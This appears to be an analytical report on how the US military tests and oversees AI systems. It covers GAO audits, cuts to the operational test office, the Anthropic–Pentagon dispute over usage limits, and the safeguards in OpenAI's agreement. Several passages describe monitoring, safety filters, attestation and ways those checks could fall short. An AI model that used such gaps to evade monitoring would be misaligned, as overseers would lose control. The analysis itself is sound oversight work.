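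Schmidt and Guertin, two former directors of the Pentagon's operational test office, accept much of this in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), written with the software engineer John Robert. They want forces to be able to update weapons in days or weeks, and note that the US Navy updated its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024. But they warn that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can objectively assess it. They want developers' test results to count earlier towards operational findings, with independent testers still checking the work. They write that programme offices in a hurry sometimes accept a higher risk of failure in combat to reduce the risk to their budget or schedule.

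The former heads of the test office do not think simulation can close the gap yet. Developers of the first combat simulator for the F-35 fighter underestimated the job and had to start again. The second version worked well, but the factory had built more than 1,000 aircraft by the time it was ready. Engineers could still correct the faults that the tests exposed, but at greater cost than if they had found them earlier. The former heads have an obvious reason to value testing, but the F-35 case supports part of Stanley's argument as well as their own, because good test tools arrived too late to be most useful.

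Fielding an agent early tests it only if someone records its mistakes. Stanley's figures from Iran include no count of wrong targets, so they support the claim that troops find Maven useful, but not a claim about its accuracy. The consequences of a mistake also matter, because an officer can correct a poor supply summary and the developers can learn from it, but people may die if the officer misses a wrong target that the agent proposed.

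A background trial avoids that problem. At 100 proposals a day, collecting 1,000 takes ten days, a short delay for a headquarters that isn't already under attack. Collecting the 30,000 needed to show an error rate below one in 10,000 would take 300 days, and by then the enemy and the software would probably have changed. Early fielding is therefore easiest to justify for tasks where people can reverse mistakes, and for sensor choices whose effects a background trial cannot reproduce, provided that an independent sensor continues to monitor what the agent ignores.

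## Audits of military AI testing and the dispute over suppliers' limits

Background trials and expiry dates for evidence help only if someone has the time and authority to insist on them. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has examined how far the US Defense Department follows its own guidance on AI. A dispute between the department and Anthropic has also raised the question of whether a supplier may decide that its model is unfit for weapons.

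### Ten projects out of at least 378

In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reviewed "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach consists of ethical principles from 2020, six tenets from a 2021 memo and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks. The tenets encourage verification, department-wide oversight and real-time monitoring, but unlike Directive 3000.09, they are not binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

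GAO surveyed the five armed services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) dates the survey to June–August 2025 and gives most of these answers:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Project requirements that match the tenets | Four said there were none |
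| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The six officials who reported risks may have looked harder than the four who did not. It is more worrying that three did not know whether there would be monitoring, though some projects were at an early stage and their teams might reasonably not have decided yet. Seven expected monitoring, but it was still only planned, so nobody could check whether it worked.

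GAO warns that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Even if it had picked them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%. The survey also came before the January 2026 AI strategy, the war with Iran and the launch of Agent Network, so practice may have improved or worsened since.

Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Defense Department does not have to, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses by February 2026 and that the real total was probably higher. Without a complete list, auditors cannot draw a fair sample. They would also have to decide what counts as one use, since the department's general AI platform alone had more than 60,000 agents by May.

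### Vacant posts and a council that stopped meeting

The department leaves each service and agency to apply the guidance, with help from a central Responsible AI Division. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the department had filled only three. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

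A working council is supposed to help the services and agencies share solutions, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its organisers prioritised other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, as a result, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their tasks and Air Force officials struggled to learn about other organisations' practices while building their own oversight.

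Officials raised some problems that more meetings would not solve. The Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. This makes it harder to predict where a model will fail. Testers can still measure a model's errors without this information, but they may not know which unusual conditions to try.

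GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter that defined its responsibilities and meeting schedule, and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed by email. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published its report. The department's record on older advice is more informative. GAO had asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, and noted in September 2025 that the department had supplied no further information. In April 2026, GAO found that the department did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing had worked, and the department agreed to start doing so.

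### What an auditor can establish about a weapon

Auditors like GAO's read documents, count staff and interview officials, but they do not test the systems themselves. Suppose two teams each build a drone to hunt missile trucks. The first has an oversight board and a full monitoring plan, but its drone mistakes one fuel tanker in five for a launcher. The second keeps poor records, but its drone mistakes only one in 10,000. An audit of procedures would rate the first team higher. Good procedures should still make faulty drones rarer, because they give someone the job of looking for faults, but GAO did not measure whether they did.

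An auditor can get better evidence of performance by checking test records. If a programme has 2,000 records, the auditor could pick 60 at random and compare each with the original sensor data. If all 60 match, then by the 3/*n* rule probably no more than 5% of the records are wrong. A commander would then have good reason to believe the test report, but not to rely on the drone in conditions that the testers never tried.

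### The cuts to the operational test office

Most evidence of how a weapon performs comes from operational tests. The armed services run them, and the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for major programmes and independently judges whether the tests were adequate.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within a week. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It promises savings of more than $300 million a year. In August 2026 members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind that figure.

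GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. Its staffing table shows where the office lost authorised civilian posts and where it regained some:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
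| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The 37 posts missing from the table may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished. One covered networks, space and missile defence, and the other's work included emerging technologies.

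The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the programmes it dropped had finished testing, or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. The load still rose from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly four.

Staff told GAO that they had to take on programmes outside their expertise, and that the office now had gaps in electronic warfare. Those gaps matter for any system that chooses its own frequencies or jams an enemy's. The loss of contractor support also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified a risk but did not find that a faulty weapon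 had reached troops. However, a smaller office is less likely to discover such a weapon.

Many weapons may never come under the office's oversight. The Pentagon has a faster route for buying prototypes and fielding systems rapidly, called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on this route, and its staff feared that the services could use it to avoid operational tests.

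Hegseth defended the trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The complaint about slowness is well founded. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a separate report from that December, found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, up from 10 in an earlier count. But GAO attributes much of the delay to unrealistic plans, whose faults testing reveals. If a drone cannot tell launchers from tankers, cancelling the test saves the programme office time but leaves soldiers to find the fault.

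For the December report, GAO compared the department's policies with the practices of leading companies, visited three test organisations and studied documents from eight programmes. The companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The department's policies for the two buying routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted these practices. Repeated testing would particularly suit machine-learning software that engineers keep retraining. But commercial success is only indirect evidence that the same practices would work for weapons, because enemies try to make weapons fail.

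The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which asked for agreements on continuing feedback from users, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. By August 2026 the department had carried out none of the 13, according to a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026). The letter adds that all the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Its signatories oppose the cuts, but anyone could check their claim about the website. The reports were among the few public accounts of how weapons performed in tests.

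### A new command by October 2027

While the test office works with fewer people, Hegseth is creating a headquarters to get autonomous weapons into service faster. On 30 September 2026, he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability. The Pentagon plans to propose a commander to President Trump by 7 January.

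None of the other milestones that Vincent lists concerns testing. They cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics and talks with Congress about powers to buy equipment. This omission does not prove neglect, because the memo is one page long and sets a deadline for a headquarters, not for a particular weapon. But the memo leaves 305 days, which is little time to gather new evidence and barely enough for the 300-day background trial that a one-in-10,000 error rate would require.

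The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces, so its leaders will have reasons to accept equipment quickly. An independent tester would be a useful check on them. The operational test office could take that role, as the Senate committee's draft defence bill proposed, but it has 45 civilian posts and would need more people to do the job properly.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

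A supplier can also act as a check by refusing to let customers use its model for tasks it considers unsafe. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses of its model, and gave it three days to agree.

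Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable. An AI agent's behaviour is difficult to predict from its test results, which supports his caution. But he gave no error rate in the statement and did not specify what rate would be good enough.

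Anthropic's ban also still allowed Claude to be used in much of the kill chain, including in Maven, so it offered little protection against analysts who approve proposals too quickly.

The government argued that the company's restrictions were themselves a danger, because a supplier able to alter or restrict a model could make it fail during an operation. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. In a court filing that month, an Anthropic executive denied that the company could alter Claude or switch it off while the military was using it.

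Two courts ruled differently under different laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

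On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

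Lin's finding was about the government's motive, and the appeals court's was about whether the department had enough support for its judgment of risk. Neither ruling settles whether Claude is fit to control a weapon, and nobody had to present a count of wrongful engagements in either case.

Testers could measure part of what each side fears. They could address Anthropic's concern by running the model through realistic encounters and counting how often it selects the wrong target. They could address the government's by sending it 3,000 lawful requests from an exercise and counting the refusals. If there were none, that would support a claim that this version of the model refuses fewer than one in 1,000 such requests. But testers could not predict from this result whether the supplier would later change the model. The department could guard against that by running a fixed, digitally signed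 copy on its own computers and accepting updates only after new tests. The supplier could still end the contract, and the fixed copy would fall behind newer models.

Neither side has all the evidence it would need to make a sound decision alone. Anthropic knows how it trained the model, while the department knows the weapon, the mission and the enemy. Their interests could also distort their judgment, because a supplier has a reputation to protect and the department wants the capability.

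### What OpenAI's agreement lets outsiders check

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. At the end of February 2026, the company published a description of the agreement and some of its wording. The agreement allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said that it ruled out using them to direct autonomous weapons and listed several safeguards.

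| Safeguard | How it could fall short | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The models run in the cloud, not on weapons or other equipment in the field | A data link could carry a model's orders to a launcher | An inspector with access to the networks |
| OpenAI runs its own safety filters | A harmless-looking request could form part of an attack | Testers with security clearance |
| OpenAI staff with security clearance stay involved | They may have too many requests to review | An inspector with staffing records and logs |
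| The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Policy may not require it | Anyone can read the published clause, but not check compliance |

The cloud restriction would keep a model out of a drone that has to work without a radio link, but would not by itself exclude it from a connected kill chain, because a few seconds of delay would fit easily within the 20 seconds the Army reported for Project Convergence.

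The contract clause depends on what policy requires, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop for every autonomous weapon. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies in force when the parties signed it, so the terms would not loosen if the department weakens the directive in an update. Outsiders would need the complete contract to judge how strong that protection is.

The government's argument against Anthropic also applies to some of these safeguards. If OpenAI controls the filters, it can block a request during an operation, and a faulty filter could do the same by accident. The clearest difference is that OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" in its contract and Anthropic did not. After the appeals ruling, other suppliers may find it hard to tell which restrictions the department will tolerate. CCIA, an industry association, made a similar complaint about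 uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

An outsider can therefore verify some of the agreement's wording but not how it operates. An inspector with security clearance could use hardware attestation to confirm which versions of the model and filters were running. The inspector could then send test requests through the filters and trace a random sample of real requests to see whether any led to an attack that no person had decided to make.
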